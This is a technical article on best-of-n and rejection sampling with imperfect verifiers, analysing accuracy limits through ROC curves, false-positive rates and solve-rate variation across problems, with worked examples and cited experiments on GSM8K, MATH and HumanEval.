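If wrong answers' scores are more widely spread than correct answers' scores, the limit is 0%, no matter how much higher correct answers score on average. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats best-of-n as a competition between the highest score among about np correct answers and the highest score among about n(1 − p) wrong ones. The highest of m normal scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 ln m) standard deviations. As n grows, the group with the larger standard deviation therefore ends up with the higher top score, whatever the difference between the means.

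Suppose wrong answers have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while correct answers have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The area under the ROC curve is 91%, slightly higher than for verifiers A and B. With a solve rate of 20%, best-of-n accuracy rises to about 63% at 20 samples, then falls to 52% at 100 and 23% at 1,000. The ROC curve drops below the diagonal only where F is under 0.135%, which is too close to the corner to see on an ordinary plot.

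So a small error in modelling the tail can cause a large error in the limit. Measurements in *UniScale* (2026), which uses verifier scores to allocate computation between models, show how this might happen. Wrong answers had a mean score of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.29. Correct answers had a mean of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 0.18. Fitting normal distributions to these figures would predict a limit of zero, because the wrong answers are more spread out. But under that fit, the likelihood ratio only starts to fall at scores above 1.06, and the scores stop at 1. The predicted collapse would come entirely from scores that the verifier can't give. (These figures also pool many questions, so they don't describe the curve for any one of them.)

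Iyengar found the same sensitivity when forecasting best-of-n accuracy for a coding agent on SWE-Bench Verified. The forecast was 5 points too high with tails taken from the data and 7 points too low with normal tails.

### When many answers tie at the top score

Scores often bunch at the top of the scale. In UniScale's data, most correct answers scored close to 1. A judge model that rates answers from 0 to 10 may give a large share of them a 10. When several answers tie for the top score, best-of-n can only choose among them at random.

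For discrete scores, *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) gives an exact formula for the accuracy. Let Q(s) be the probability that one sample scores s or less, with Q = 0 below the lowest score. The probability that the highest of n scores is exactly s is Q(s)^n − Q(s − 1)^n. The accuracy is the sum, over all scores s, of this probability times the precision among answers that score s. As n grows, every term approaches zero except the one for the highest score the verifier uses, so the accuracy approaches the precision among answers with that score.

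Suppose 60% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones get a judge's top score, 10, and the solve rate is 20%. Of all samples, 12% are correct and score 10, and 8% are wrong and score 10, so the limit is 12/20 = 60%. With 20 samples, there's a 99% chance that at least one scores 10, and accuracy has almost stopped changing. The limit doesn't depend on how well the judge separates answers rated 3 from answers rated 7, because the judge is in effect an accept/reject verifier with t = 60% and f = 10%.

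The slope formula gives the same result if we draw the ROC curve with straight lines between the points for successive thresholds. The first segment runs from (0, 0) to (10%, 60%), so its slope is 6, and the formula gives 1.2/(1.2 + 0.8) = 60%. Dorner and colleagues justify the straight lines by imagining a tiny random amount added to each score. This breaks ties at random, as best-of-n already does, and never changes the order of answers with different scores.

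The discrete formula also implies that accuracy never falls as n grows if precision never falls as the score rises. But if answers rated 9 are correct 80% of the time and those rated 10 only 60%, accuracy can rise at first and then fall as the samples become almost certain to include a 10.

Choosing the highest-scoring answer works better than relying on a simple accept-or-reject verdict on some tasks but not others. Iyengar compared the two on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using a score called Weaver that combines many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, picking the answer with the highest Weaver score gave 86–93% accuracy for 4 to 64 samples, compared with about 81% for picking at random among answers that language-model judges accepted. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, picking the highest Weaver score gave about 43%, compared with 46–49% for a single judge call.

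### When accuracy falls with more samples

Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-n accuracy on a problem can fall as n grows only if the ROC curve is non-concave, meaning that over some range of scores, a higher score is weaker evidence of correctness than a lower one. Such a range always exists when the scores of right and wrong answers are modeled as normal distributions with different spreads. If the wrong answers' scores are more spread out, the range is at the high end.

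Researchers who study medical diagnosis often treat such curves as unrealistic. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, a paper on simulating doctors' ratings of medical images, notes that the dips below the diagonal don't appear when researchers fit normal-score curves to reliable data sets, and treats this as strong evidence that real curves don't have them.

Experiments with language-model verifiers provide contrary evidence. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) generated 20,000 answers to each question in several benchmarks and resampled from them to simulate best-of-n with four reward models. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy with the smallest reward model, OASST, rose at first and then fell. When Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, generated the answers, best-of-8,192 was 5.6% less accurate than a single attempt.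 Dorner and colleagues' theorem implies that the ROC curve is non-concave on at least some of those questions.

The other three reward models were larger, and with each of them best-of-8,192 was still more accurate than a single attempt on GSM8K. The largest, ARMO-RM, improved accuracy by 13.1%. Accuracy could have peaked at a smaller n and then partly declined, so this gain doesn't show that ARMO-RM's curves are concave.

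The difference from medicine may be due to the number of samples. A few hundred scans are unlikely to include a one-in-ten-thousand case, but 8,192 sampled answers are quite likely to include one that rare, and best-of-n will submit it if it has the highest score.

### Why small trials can't determine the limit

Dorner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the verifier, we can't find the limit by measuring accuracy at small n and extending the trend. Whatever accuracy we observe up to some n, there are verifiers with a limit of 0% and others with a limit of 100% that match it as closely as we like.

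The proof changes only the scores of the highest-scoring wrong answers. Verifier A has a limit of 67%. Suppose we change the scores of the 0.01% of wrong answers that it ranks highest. If they scored above every correct answer, the limit would be 0%. If they scored low enough that only correct answers remained at the top, the limit would be 100%. In best-of-100, either change can affect the result only if the generator produces at least one of those wrong answers, which has a probability of at most 100 × 0.8 × 0.0001, or 0.8%. The accuracies of verifier A and its two altered versions would therefore be within a percentage point of each other at every n up to 100.

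If the accuracy curve is concave, accuracy can't fall as n grows, so accuracy at a small n is a lower bound on the limit. But concavity gives no useful upper bound, since a concave curve that fits the same results can have a limit of 100%. For rejection sampling, a concave curve can also flatten right after the last observation, even if accuracy was still rising there.

To narrow the range, we need information about the highest scores, such as labels for many top-scoring answers or a justified assumption about the tail. Later sections cover estimating the limit from labelled samples.

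### Experiments on GSM8K and MATH-500

Dorner and colleagues checked their formulas with models from the Qwen3 and Llama families, using them as both generators and verifiers. The generators' prompts included five worked examples before each question. The verifiers reasoned about each answer step by step and then rated it from 0 to 10. In some experiments, each verifier rated every answer five times and the researchers averaged the ratings, which gave finer scores and fewer ties.

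For individual questions, they ran Qwen3-1.7B on the GSM8K test set and selected the first questions it got wrong. They drew 1,000 answers to each and scored them with the verifiers. They estimated each verifier's ROC curve from these scores, used it to predict accuracy, and compared the predictions with simulated runs of rejection sampling and best-of-n.

The predictions were very close. On one question, with Llama-3.2-3B as the generator, rejection sampling consistently beat best-of-n for both verifiers, even though one verifier's curve was partly non-concave. Prediction errors for this question stayed below one percentage point. On another question, several verifiers gave almost identical best-of-n accuracy up to three samples and then diverged, as the theory allows.

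However, the researchers used the same 1,000 answers to draw the ROC curves and to simulate the runs. The close match shows that the formulas are right and that assuming independence causes little error, but not that a curve drawn from one set of answers would predict accuracy on a new set. That prediction is harder because the limit depends on the few highest scores.

Rejection sampling often stopped after a few samples even at the highest possible threshold, because the verifier gave many answers the maximum score. To plot results with more samples, the researchers made the verifier randomly reject some of those answers too. This doesn't improve accuracy, because the rejected answers have the same score as the accepted ones, so the curve becomes flat.

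They also ran both methods on the full GSM8K and MATH-500 test sets, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B as verifiers. Here they capped rejection sampling at 25 samples and counted an abstention as a failure. On both sets, rejection sampling was more accurate than best-of-n for the same average number of samples, and the gap closed as that number grew. On GSM8K, the two verifiers performed equally well with few samples but differed noticeably with more.

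The theorems apply to single problems. Results on whole test sets support them only indirectly, because these results average over problems with different ROC curves and solve rates.

### If only the mean squared error is known

Sometimes the only figure available for a reward model is its mean squared error, the average squared difference between its score and the true value (1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one). This isn't enough to find the limit. Suppose the solve rate is 20% and consider two reward models:

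- The first gives every correct answer a 1 and every wrong answer 0.1. Its mean squared error is 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008, and its limit is 100%.
- The second gives correct answers 0.99 and nearly all wrong answers 0, but gives a 1 to a few wrong answers that make up 0.8% of all samples. Its mean squared error is also about 0.008, and its limit is 0%.

With the second reward model, best-of-n sampling is 84% accurate at 20 samples, because 20 samples usually include none of the wrong answers that score 1. Accuracy falls to 45% at 100 samples and to almost zero at 1,000.

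Huang and colleagues prove what the mean squared error does guarantee. In their analysis, the error is an average over the generator's own answers to one problem. Writing it as ε², and provided n is at least 1/p, their bound for right-or-wrong answers is, up to a constant factor,

shortfall from 100% ≤ e^(−np) + √(nε²)

The first term covers the risk that no sample is correct, and it shrinks quickly as n grows. The second covers the risk that best-of-n picks a badly scored answer, and it grows with n. In the example, √(nε²) passes 1 at 125 samples, after which the bound guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues also construct problems, allowing graded rewards as well as right-or-wrong ones, in which the loss from best-of-n grows like the second term, apart from logarithmic factors.

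The bound is therefore useful only for moderate n. It is tightest when n is around (1/p) ln(1/ε), where it limits the shortfall to roughly √(ε² ln(1/ε)/p), up to a constant. The same mean squared error gives a much weaker guarantee on a hard problem, because correct answers are rarer and take more samples to find, and each extra sample is another chance for a large scoring error.

Huang and colleagues also propose a different selection method, called inference-time pessimism. It accepts answers at random, with a probability that increases with the score but has a limit on how strongly it can favour rare, high-scoring answers. Its guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows. In the GSM8K experiment with OASST and Phi-3-Mini, it finished 0.9% above single-attempt accuracy, while best-of-n finished 5.6% below. With the two largest reward models, best-of-n did about as well as inference-time pessimism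 or slightly better. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because all their tasks have right-or-wrong answers, for which best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already close to the best possible guarantee.

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) connects this approach with the ROC curve. It measures how far a sampling method falls short of the best achievable reward, and finds that the exact shortfall depends on both the ROC curve and how well the generator covers good answers. The same mean squared error is compatible with many ROC curves, including some with a few disastrous errors among the highest scores, so it can give only a worst-case guarantee.

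## Averaging over easy and hard problems

So far, each limit has applied to a single problem. Reporting accuracy on a benchmark, or predicting how many of this week's bug reports an agent will fix, requires the limit for a whole set of problems, each with its own p, t and f. Putting the set's average p, t and f into the formula usually gives too high a limit, by 12 points in the main example below.

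### Average the precisions, not the rates

As n grows, accuracy on each problem approaches that problem's precision. Accuracy on the set is the average over its problems, so it approaches the average of their precisions. For m problems,

limit for the set = (1/m) × Σ tᵢpᵢ / (tᵢpᵢ + fᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

With a scored verifier, each problem's term becomes the limit found from that problem's ROC curve. If the verifier accepts no answers to a problem, its precision on that problem is zero divided by zero. Iyengar sets it to zero because the system never gives an answer.

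Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, apply the same rule to measure how much a verifier helps. They draw 64 answers to each problem, calculate the fraction of accepted answers that are correct, and then average this fraction over the problems. If the verifier rejects all 64, they use the generator's accuracy without a verifier, which suits a system that must submit an answer.

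Pooling means counting all samples regardless of which problem they answer. The pooled solve rate is the average of p, the pooled t is the share of all correct samples that the verifier accepts, and the pooled f is the share of all wrong samples that it accepts. Putting these three into the formula gives the number of correct acceptances divided by the number of all acceptances, or Σaᵢ/Σsᵢ in the earlier notation. This is the precision of a system that draws one sample per problem.

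Pooled precision is also an average of the problems' precisions, but it gives more weight to problems on which the verifier accepts more often. In the limit, every problem counts equally, because each one ends with exactly one submission (unless the verifier accepts nothing there). The difference between the two is

pooled precision − limit = Cov(s, precision) / average s

where Cov is the covariance across problems. Easy problems tend to have both a high acceptance probability and a high precision. That makes the covariance positive and the pooled figure too high.

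### A model with two kinds of problem

Stroebl and colleagues describe a simple model using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on HumanEval. They call a problem easy if Llama solves it at least half the time. 58% of the problems are easy, with an average solve rate of 87%, and the other 42% are hard, with an average solve rate of 13%. The verifier, HumanEval's original tests, accepts every correct program (t = 100%) and a quarter of the wrong ones (f = 25%).

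| | Share of problems | Solve rate | Chance that a sample is accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 58% | 87% | 90% | 96.4% |
| Hard | 42% | 13% | 35% | 37.4% |
| Pooled | 100% | 55.9% | 67% | 83.5% |

The true limit is 0.58 × 96.4% + 0.42 × 37.4% = 71.6%, whereas the pooled rates give 83.5%. Unlimited sampling therefore improves on a single attempt by 16 points, not the 28 implied by the pooled rates.

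### Why variation in the solve rate lowers the limit

The same thing happens with any mixture of solve rates, as long as t and f are the same for every problem and t is greater than f. To see why, treat precision as a function of the solve rate:

g(p) = tp / (f + (t − f)p)

Its slope is

g′(p) = tf / (f + (t − f)p)²

With f above zero, the slope is positive but gets smaller as p rises, so the curve is concave. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a concave function is never more than the function of the average. The average of g(pᵢ) is therefore at most g(average p), and they are equal only if every problem has the same solve rate. (If t equals f, the curve is a straight line and variation makes no difference. If t is below f, the curve bends the other way and variation raises the limit.)

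In the two-type model, the curve passes through 37.4% at p = 13% and 96.4% at p = 87%. At p = 55.9%, a straight line between these two points is at 71.6%, while the curve is at 83.5%.

Concavity also gives a lower bound. The curve runs from g(0) = 0 to g(1) = 1, so it lies on or above the straight line between those points, and every problem's precision is at least its solve rate. For a verifier with fixed t and f, the limit therefore lies between single-attempt accuracy and pooled precision, here 55.9% and 83.5%. The limit would be 55.9% if the model always solved that share of the problems and never solved the rest, because extra samples would not help. It would reach 83.5% if all the problems were equally hard.

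The values 87% and 13% are also averages over problems that differ. If f were 25% throughout, the spread within each group would put the limit slightly below 71.6%.

Precision reaches 50% when the odds of a correct sample, p/(1 − p), equal f/t. Problems with odds well above f/t contribute almost their full share to a set's limit, and those with odds well below it contribute almost nothing, so this threshold helps in estimating the limit quickly.

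### The spread of solve rates on MATH

In the MATH example from the first section, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average solve rate of 27% implied 96% coverage at ten samples, but Iyengar measured 61%. The model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. If we set their solve rates to zero, the other 84 have an average solve rate of 41%, and treating those 84 as equally hard gives 65% coverage across all 128. Separating out the 44 hardest problems therefore accounts for most of the gap.

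We can use the same split to get a rough limit. With t = 90% and f = 10%, an average solve rate of 27% would give a limit of 77%. But precision is 86% on the 84 solvable problems, which make up 66% of the set, so the limit is 57%. Giving each of the other 44 problems a solve rate of 1% instead of zero would add only about three points.

Yet those problems matter greatly for coverage, which reaches 98% on this set with enough samples. Most of the 44 must therefore have some correct samples, but so few that false acceptances far outnumber them.

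Much of the difficulty comes from the problems themselves rather than from one model's weaknesses. Iyengar compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Google's Gemma-7B and found a correlation of 0.80 between their solve rates. On 38 of the 128 problems, both models succeed less than 5% of the time. Coding agents show a similar pattern. Of the 500 issues in SWE-Bench Verified, 26 were solved by none of the 175 systems in a public collection of results, and 67 (which appears to include the 26) were solved by fewer than 5% of the systems.

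### Why later acceptances are less reliable

Precision is the same at every attempt on a single problem, but it can change between attempts when averaged over a set of problems. The table shows rejection sampling in the two-type model.

| Attempt | Problems still unanswered before it | Share of those that are easy | Precision of an acceptance at this attempt | Accuracy so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
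| 1 | 100% | 58% | 83.5% | 55.9% |
| 2 | 33% | 17% | 58.0% | 64.4% |
| 3 | 18% | 3% | 41.8% | 67.2% |
| 4 | 12% | 0.5% | 38.1% | 68.8% |
| Limit | 0% | 0% | 37.4% | 71.6% |

Suppose 580 of 1,000 problems are easy and 420 are hard. On the first attempt, the verifier accepts answers to 523 easy problems and 146 hard ones, which leaves about 57 easy problems and 274 hard ones for the second attempt. By the fourth, nearly all of the remaining problems are hard, and precision has fallen almost to 37.4%, the precision on a hard problem. Precision on each individual problem stays the same, but the mix shifts toward hard problems because each rejection is evidence that a problem is hard.

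In general, precision at attempt k is

Σ aᵢ(1 − sᵢ)^(k−1) / Σ sᵢ(1 − sᵢ)^(k−1)

For large k, the problems with the smallest s dominate both sums.

Accuracy keeps rising with more attempts, because an abstention counts as a failure and even a 37% chance of being right is better than none. But the share of submitted answers that are correct falls from 83.5% after one attempt to 74% after four, so stopping early can be better if a wrong answer does more harm than an abstention.

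Stroebl and colleagues saw the same trend in real samples. On HumanEval+, the share of accepted programs that were wrong increased with the number of attempts, which they attribute to most problems being either very easy or very hard for a model. The increase was steep for Llama 3.1 70B but much more gradual for the Code Llama and Command models, and they found no intuitive reason for the difference. The more gradual increase could come from less polarised solve rates or from a lower false positive rate on the hard problems.

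### False-positive amplification

Rao and colleagues call this effect false-positive amplification and prove a version of it, assuming that t is 100% and f is the same for every problem. The likelihood that the verifier first accepts an answer on attempt N is s(1 − s)^(N−1). Each additional rejection multiplies this likelihood by 1 − s, which is smaller for problems with a higher solve rate. A later first acceptance therefore lowers both our estimate of p and the chance that the accepted answer is correct.

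Their proof starts from the assumption that all solve rates are equally common, though the argument works for any spread. For that uniform case, the integrals give a simple result:

false discovery rate at attempt N = Nf / (1 + Nf)

With f = 10%, this is 9% at the first attempt, 29% at the fourth and 44% at the eighth. It tends to 100% as N grows, because the remaining problems have solve rates close to zero.

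The human grading mentioned in the first section tested this prediction. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, wrote up to eight answers to each mathematics problem, and a program compared the final answers with a key. The researchers sorted the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected answer. They drew 100 accepted answers at random from each of three groups, and three mathematicians with PhDs graded them without knowing which group each answer came from.

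| Attempts needed | Wrong, according to human graders | According to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | According to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

The two language-model judges each graded 1,000 accepted answers per group. They found far fewer errors than the humans did, but their error rates rise by a similar factor. With only 100 human grades per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could be chance, but the difference between 28% and 49% is about three standard errors.

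The uniform model fits these figures fairly well. With a false positive rate of 19%, it matches the 28% at two attempts and predicts 37–44% and 49–61% for the later groups, a slightly steeper rise than the graders found.

However, most of the accepted answers counted as wrong must reach the right result through faulty reasoning, because the program accepts an answer only if it matches the key. Rao and colleagues count a lucky guess as a false positive, which makes sense for choosing training examples, their main concern. A user who needs only the right number would count many fewer errors. The first group also leaves out the easiest problems, because it includes only problems where one of the first two answers was rejected.

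In a second experiment, Rao and colleagues changed the key to "0" for 20% of the training problems, so that the checker would normally reject a correct answer and accept a zero. Llama-3.1-8B produced an answer matching the false key 4.3% of the time with two samples per problem and 28.1% of the time with 16. On these problems, extra sampling mostly replaces abstentions with wrong submissions.

### When the false positive rate also varies

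Variation in f has the opposite effect to variation in p. With p and t fixed, precision is a convex function of f that drops quickly as f rises from zero and then levels off. By Jensen's inequality, spreading the same average f unevenly over otherwise identical problems raises the limit. Suppose every problem has a solve rate of 20% and t = 90%. If f is 5% on all of them, the limit is 82%. If f is 50% on a tenth of the problems and zero on the rest, the average is still 5% but the limit is 93%.

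Real test suites are often this uneven. Iyengar ran CodeContests programs against the public tests and found that f was zero on most problems and large on a few. Stroebl and colleagues attribute their results largely to weak tests on some of the problems. Test precision was below 90% on 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems they analysed and 128 of the 321 MBPP problems.

The pooled figures can't show this unevenness. If f in the two-type model is instead zero on half of the hard problems and 50% on the other half, a single attempt still has 55.9% accuracy and 83.5% precision. But the limit rises from 71.6% to 81.7%, because the hard problems with f = 0 now always end with a correct answer.

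This change also breaks the pattern of false-positive amplification. Precision falls from 83.5% at the first attempt to 64% at the third, then climbs to 99% at the tenth. The problems that take longest are now those where the verifier rejects every wrong answer, and a late acceptance there is always correct. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that f is constant. A late acceptance is less likely to be correct than an early one if the verifier is about equally lenient on all problems, but it can be more likely to be correct if the verifier is very strict on some hard problems.

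So the relationship between f and difficulty matters, as well as the average. A high false positive rate does little harm on problems the generator nearly always solves, because there are few wrong answers to accept. On hard problems, the same rate can reduce precision to almost nothing. Iyengar found that judges' error rates vary with difficulty, which affects how those rates should be estimated.

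### When the true positive rate also varies

Precision is a concave function of t, so variation in t lowers the limit, just as variation in p does. The limit falls most when t is lowest on the hard problems. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern when they used 15 language models as both generators and verifiers on 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 questions testing knowledge and reasoning, split into four groups by difficulty. The verifiers accepted correct answers more often as problems got easier, but their ability to reject wrong answers showed no consistent trend.

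In the original two-type model, lowering t to 60% on the hard problems reduces precision on them from 37.4% to 26.4% and the limit for the whole set from 71.6% to 67.0%.

The extreme case is a verifier that rejects everything on some problems. In *VerifierBench*, language-model agents write a checking program for each of 222 tasks, and the benchmark tests each program on hidden right and wrong solutions. In a batch written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 68 to 75 of the 222 programs rejected every solution they were tested on, depending on which of four settings was used. Those programs caused 93–96% of all false rejections.

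One task was to submit a customer's credit-card application. The agent's program omitted a harmless lookup from its list of permitted operations, so it rejected all nine valid solutions that used the lookup. Drawing more samples wouldn't help unless the generator happened to avoid the lookup.

In the benchmark's main results, the same model's programs accepted 67% of correct solutions and at most 5.4% of wrong ones. If these rates held on every task, a t of 67% would only slow the system down, and the formula would give a limit of about 93% for a generator with a solve rate of 50%. But if the programs for about a third of the tasks never accept anything, the system can't solve those tasks, and the limit can't be above 66–69%.

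### How quickly the average approaches its limit

On a single problem, each extra sample multiplies the shortfall from the limit by 1 − s. The average shortfall across many problems can shrink much more slowly, because the problems with the smallest s remain unanswered long after the others are close to their limits.

The effect is easiest to see with a perfect verifier, where accuracy equals coverage. If solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average probability that all n samples miss is

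∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1)

The shortfall for the whole set is 9% after 10 samples, 1% after 100, and 0.1% after 1,000. Halving it takes about twice as many samples, even though accuracy on each problem approaches its limit exponentially.

More generally, suppose the density of solve rates near zero behaves like Cp^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. For large n, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), and substituting z = np, as *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) does, gives

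shortfall ≈ C ∫₀^∞ p^(b−1) e^(−np) dp = C Γ(b) n^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which is just a constant once b is fixed. After n samples, the problems still unsolved are mostly those with solve rates below about 1/n, and their share of the set is roughly proportional to n^(−b). A small b means many nearly impossible problems. At b = 1/4, halving the shortfall takes 16 times as many samples.

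*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses this to explain the power laws that Brown and colleagues observed in coverage. It also proves the converse, that coverage can follow such a law only if the distribution of solve rates has this shape near zero. Coverage improves faster if very low solve rates are rare enough. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that when the density near zero is at most of order exp(−c/p^α), for positive constants c and α, the shortfall eventually falls faster than any power of n.

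False positives can bring accuracy close to its limit in fewer samples, but only by lowering the limit. If t and f are both at least 5% on every problem, the earlier bound for a single problem also holds for the average, and accuracy is within 1% of the limit after 90 samples. With the evenly spread solve rates from above, t = 100% and f = 5%, the limit is 88.7%, and accuracy is within 0.01 percentage points of it after 100 samples. With f = 0, the limit is 100%, but accuracy is still about one percentage point below it after 100 samples.

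When f is close to zero on some problems and not on others, the curve can have a fast part and a slow part. For this case, Iyengar proves that if the share of problems with a false positive rate below x is at most Kx^c for small x, where K and c are positive constants and t is fixed, then the shortfall is at most of order n^(−c). The shortfall may shrink faster than this, since a problem with a tiny f but a high solve rate gets an accepted answer almost at once.

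The two-type model with uneven f has a slow part of this kind. Its accuracy is 76.5% after ten attempts and 80.4% after 20, and it approaches a limit of 81.7%. With f = 25% everywhere, accuracy reaches 71.4% after ten attempts, close to its limit of 71.6%.

A curve for a whole benchmark can therefore look flat well before it reaches its limit. Suppose a tenth of the problems have a solve rate of 0.1%, and the verifier makes no mistakes on them. Going from 50 to 100 samples on these problems raises accuracy on the full set by less than half a point, but with enough samples these problems would add ten points in total.

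## Estimating the limit from a labelled sample

An accuracy curve can look flat well below its limit, so estimating each problem's precision from a labelled sample is safer than reading the limit off the curve. The sample contains several answers to each problem, each labelled with the verifier's verdict and a more reliable judgement of whether the answer is correct.

### Choosing the problems and the number of samples

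The limit for a set is an average over its problems, so the sample should contain easy and hard problems in the same proportions as in deployment. The generator, prompt and sampling settings should also match. Iyengar tested the effect of a mismatch by treating 175 coding systems submitted to SWE-Bench Verified as 175 attempts at each issue. Coverage forecasts from small samples of the oldest systems were far too low because later systems were much stronger.

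Estimating the limit requires more than one answer per problem. Suppose a generator answers a million problems once each and gets half of them right. It might have a 50% solve rate on every problem, or it might always solve half of them and never solve the rest. The results are consistent with both cases, but with t = 90% and f = 5%, the limit is 95% in the first and 50% in the second.

Singh and Singh (2026) prove the general version in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. If p is a problem's solve rate, the counts of correct answers in n samples per problem determine the averages of p, p², …, pⁿ across problems, and nothing else about the distribution of p. The probability of k failures in a row, (1 − p)^k, is a polynomial of degree k in p, so coverage is determined for up to n attempts but usually not for more. Adding problems makes the estimates of these n averages more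 precise, but estimating the averages of higher powers requires more samples per problem.

Singh and Singh used the 10,000 samples per problem that Brown and colleagues released. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH, 16 samples per problem imply that the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts could be anywhere from 0.003% to 7.6%. The full data give 3.1%. With 64 samples per problem, the range narrows to between 3.1% and 3.2%. These ranges assume an unlimited supply of similar problems, so a real, finite set of problems leaves more uncertainty. Iyengar typically uses 8 to 64 samples per problem.

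### Why the verifier can't supply the labels

If the verifier's own verdict is used as the truth label, f is zero by definition, so the estimated limit is 100% on every problem where the verifier accepts at least one answer, however weak its checks are. Stroebl and colleagues note that they would have missed the gaps they found if they had used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as both verifier and benchmark.

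If the method used to check answers makes some of the same mistakes as the verifier, it will miss some of the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. In the grading experiment by Rao and colleagues, treating the more lenient language-model judge's verdicts as the truth would have given a precision of 93% in the first group, whereas the mathematicians found 72%.

Comparing the two sets of verdicts can also expose faults in the truth check. When the strict test suite contains all of the verifier's tests, no program should pass the strict suite and fail the verifier. Stroebl and colleagues found such programs for 14 HumanEval and 29 MBPP problems and left those problems out of their analysis.

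### Labelling the accepted answers first

Accuracy after any number of samples depends only on a, the probability that a sample is both correct and accepted, and s, the probability that it is accepted. The verifier's verdicts give s without any labels. Labels on the accepted answers then give a. Labels on rejected answers do not improve the forecast for this generator and verifier.

Labelling only the samples the verifier accepts can save a lot of work. At p = 5%, t = 100% and f = 1%, a verifier accepts about 60 out of 1,000 samples, roughly 50 of them correct. Labelling those 60 gives an estimate of precision with a standard error of about 5 points. A random set of 60 samples would include only three or four accepted answers.

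We also need labels on rejected answers to predict the limit for a different generator or a different acceptance threshold, because without them we can't separate p from t. Labelling a random fraction of the rejected answers is enough.

### An estimate without a model

The simplest estimate is the share of accepted answers that are correct on each problem, averaged over the problems, with the share counted as zero if the verifier accepted nothing. Its expected value is exactly the accuracy after n samples, (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^n) averaged over problems, because each accepted answer is correct with probability a/s, regardless of how many others the verifier accepts.

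One estimate of the limit is the verifier's average precision over all problems, counting problems with no accepted answer as zero. This is too low because some of those problems would get an accepted answer with more samples. Counting all of them as one instead gives an average that is too high or, at best, correct. Apart from sampling error, the limit lies between the two averages. If the verifier accepts at least one answer on 180 of 200 problems and its precision averages 80% on those 180, the limit is between 72% and 82%.

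Stroebl and colleagues used the same two extremes to bound their results. The gap between the bounds can remain even after many samples. They drew 1,000 samples per HumanEval problem from Command Light, a Cohere model, and a substantial fraction of the problems still had no accepted program.

### How rare false positives defeat small samples

Suppose a generator writes 300 wrong answers to one problem and the verifier rejects them all. At 95% confidence, we can conclude only that f is at most about 1%, because a verifier with f = 1% has a 5% chance of rejecting 300 wrong answers in a row (0.99^300 is about 0.05). If p = 5% and t = 100%, the limit is 100% when f is zero, but it falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95), or about 84%, when f is 1%. The sample is consistent with either value.

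The table shows the guaranteed limit for other sample sizes and solve rates, with t = 100%.

| Wrong answers, all rejected | Highest f at 95% confidence | Guaranteed limit, p = 20% | p = 5% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 72% | 36% | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 96% | 84% | 50% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 99.6% | 98% | 91% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | >99.9% | 99.8% | 99% |

Guaranteeing a 99% limit at a solve rate of 1% takes about 29,000 rejected wrong answers. This number is roughly inversely proportional to the solve rate.

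Pooling wrong answers from several problems gives a weaker bound on the average f, because answers to the same problem aren't independent evidence about that average. One problem with a gap in its tests may have a high f while the rest have an f of zero. Bay and Yearick give a formula for the probability of seeing no successes in n attempts when the success rate follows a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), and it also works for false acceptances. Suppose f varies as much as in the verifier Iyengar simulated, where the beta distribution's two parameters add up to 2. If the 300 wrong answers are 30 from each of ten problems and the verifier rejects them all, the average f could still be as high as about 5%. With one wrong answer from each of 300 problems, the bound is 1% again.

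### Shrinking noisy estimates

With 32 samples on a problem whose solve rate is 5%, we'd expect one or two correct answers. That is far too few to estimate t for this problem, and the estimate of p will often be zero. A beta-binomial model handles this by using the other problems to adjust each estimate. It assumes that solve rates follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The probability of k correct answers in n samples is then

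C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. The user picks the α and β that make the observed counts on all the problems most likely. After k correct answers out of n, the distribution of that problem's solve rate is a beta distribution with parameters α + k and β + n − k.

For example, suppose the fit gives α = 0.5 and β = 1.5, so the average solve rate is 25%. A problem with no correct answers in ten samples gets an estimated solve rate of 0.5/12, or 4.2%, instead of zero.

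Putting 4.2% into the precision formula would still overestimate the precision. With t = 90% and f = 5%, the formula gives 44%, but averaging the precision over the fitted distribution for that problem gives 31%. Precision is a concave function of p, so uncertainty about p lowers the expected precision, just as variation between problems does.

The beta distribution gives no weight to a solve rate of exactly zero, so the model must account separately for problems the generator never solves. Suppose such problems make up 10% of the set and the rest follow the beta distribution above. The impossible problems always produce ten failures in a row, and so do about 34% of the solvable ones. A problem with ten failures therefore has a 25% chance of being impossible, and its expected precision drops from 31% to about 24%. Iyengar also uses a more flexible fit that spreads the solve rates over a fixed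 grid of values, including 0 and 1, without assuming a particular shape. When forecasting coverage for the 175 coding systems, this reduced the average error from 3.8 points to 2.2.

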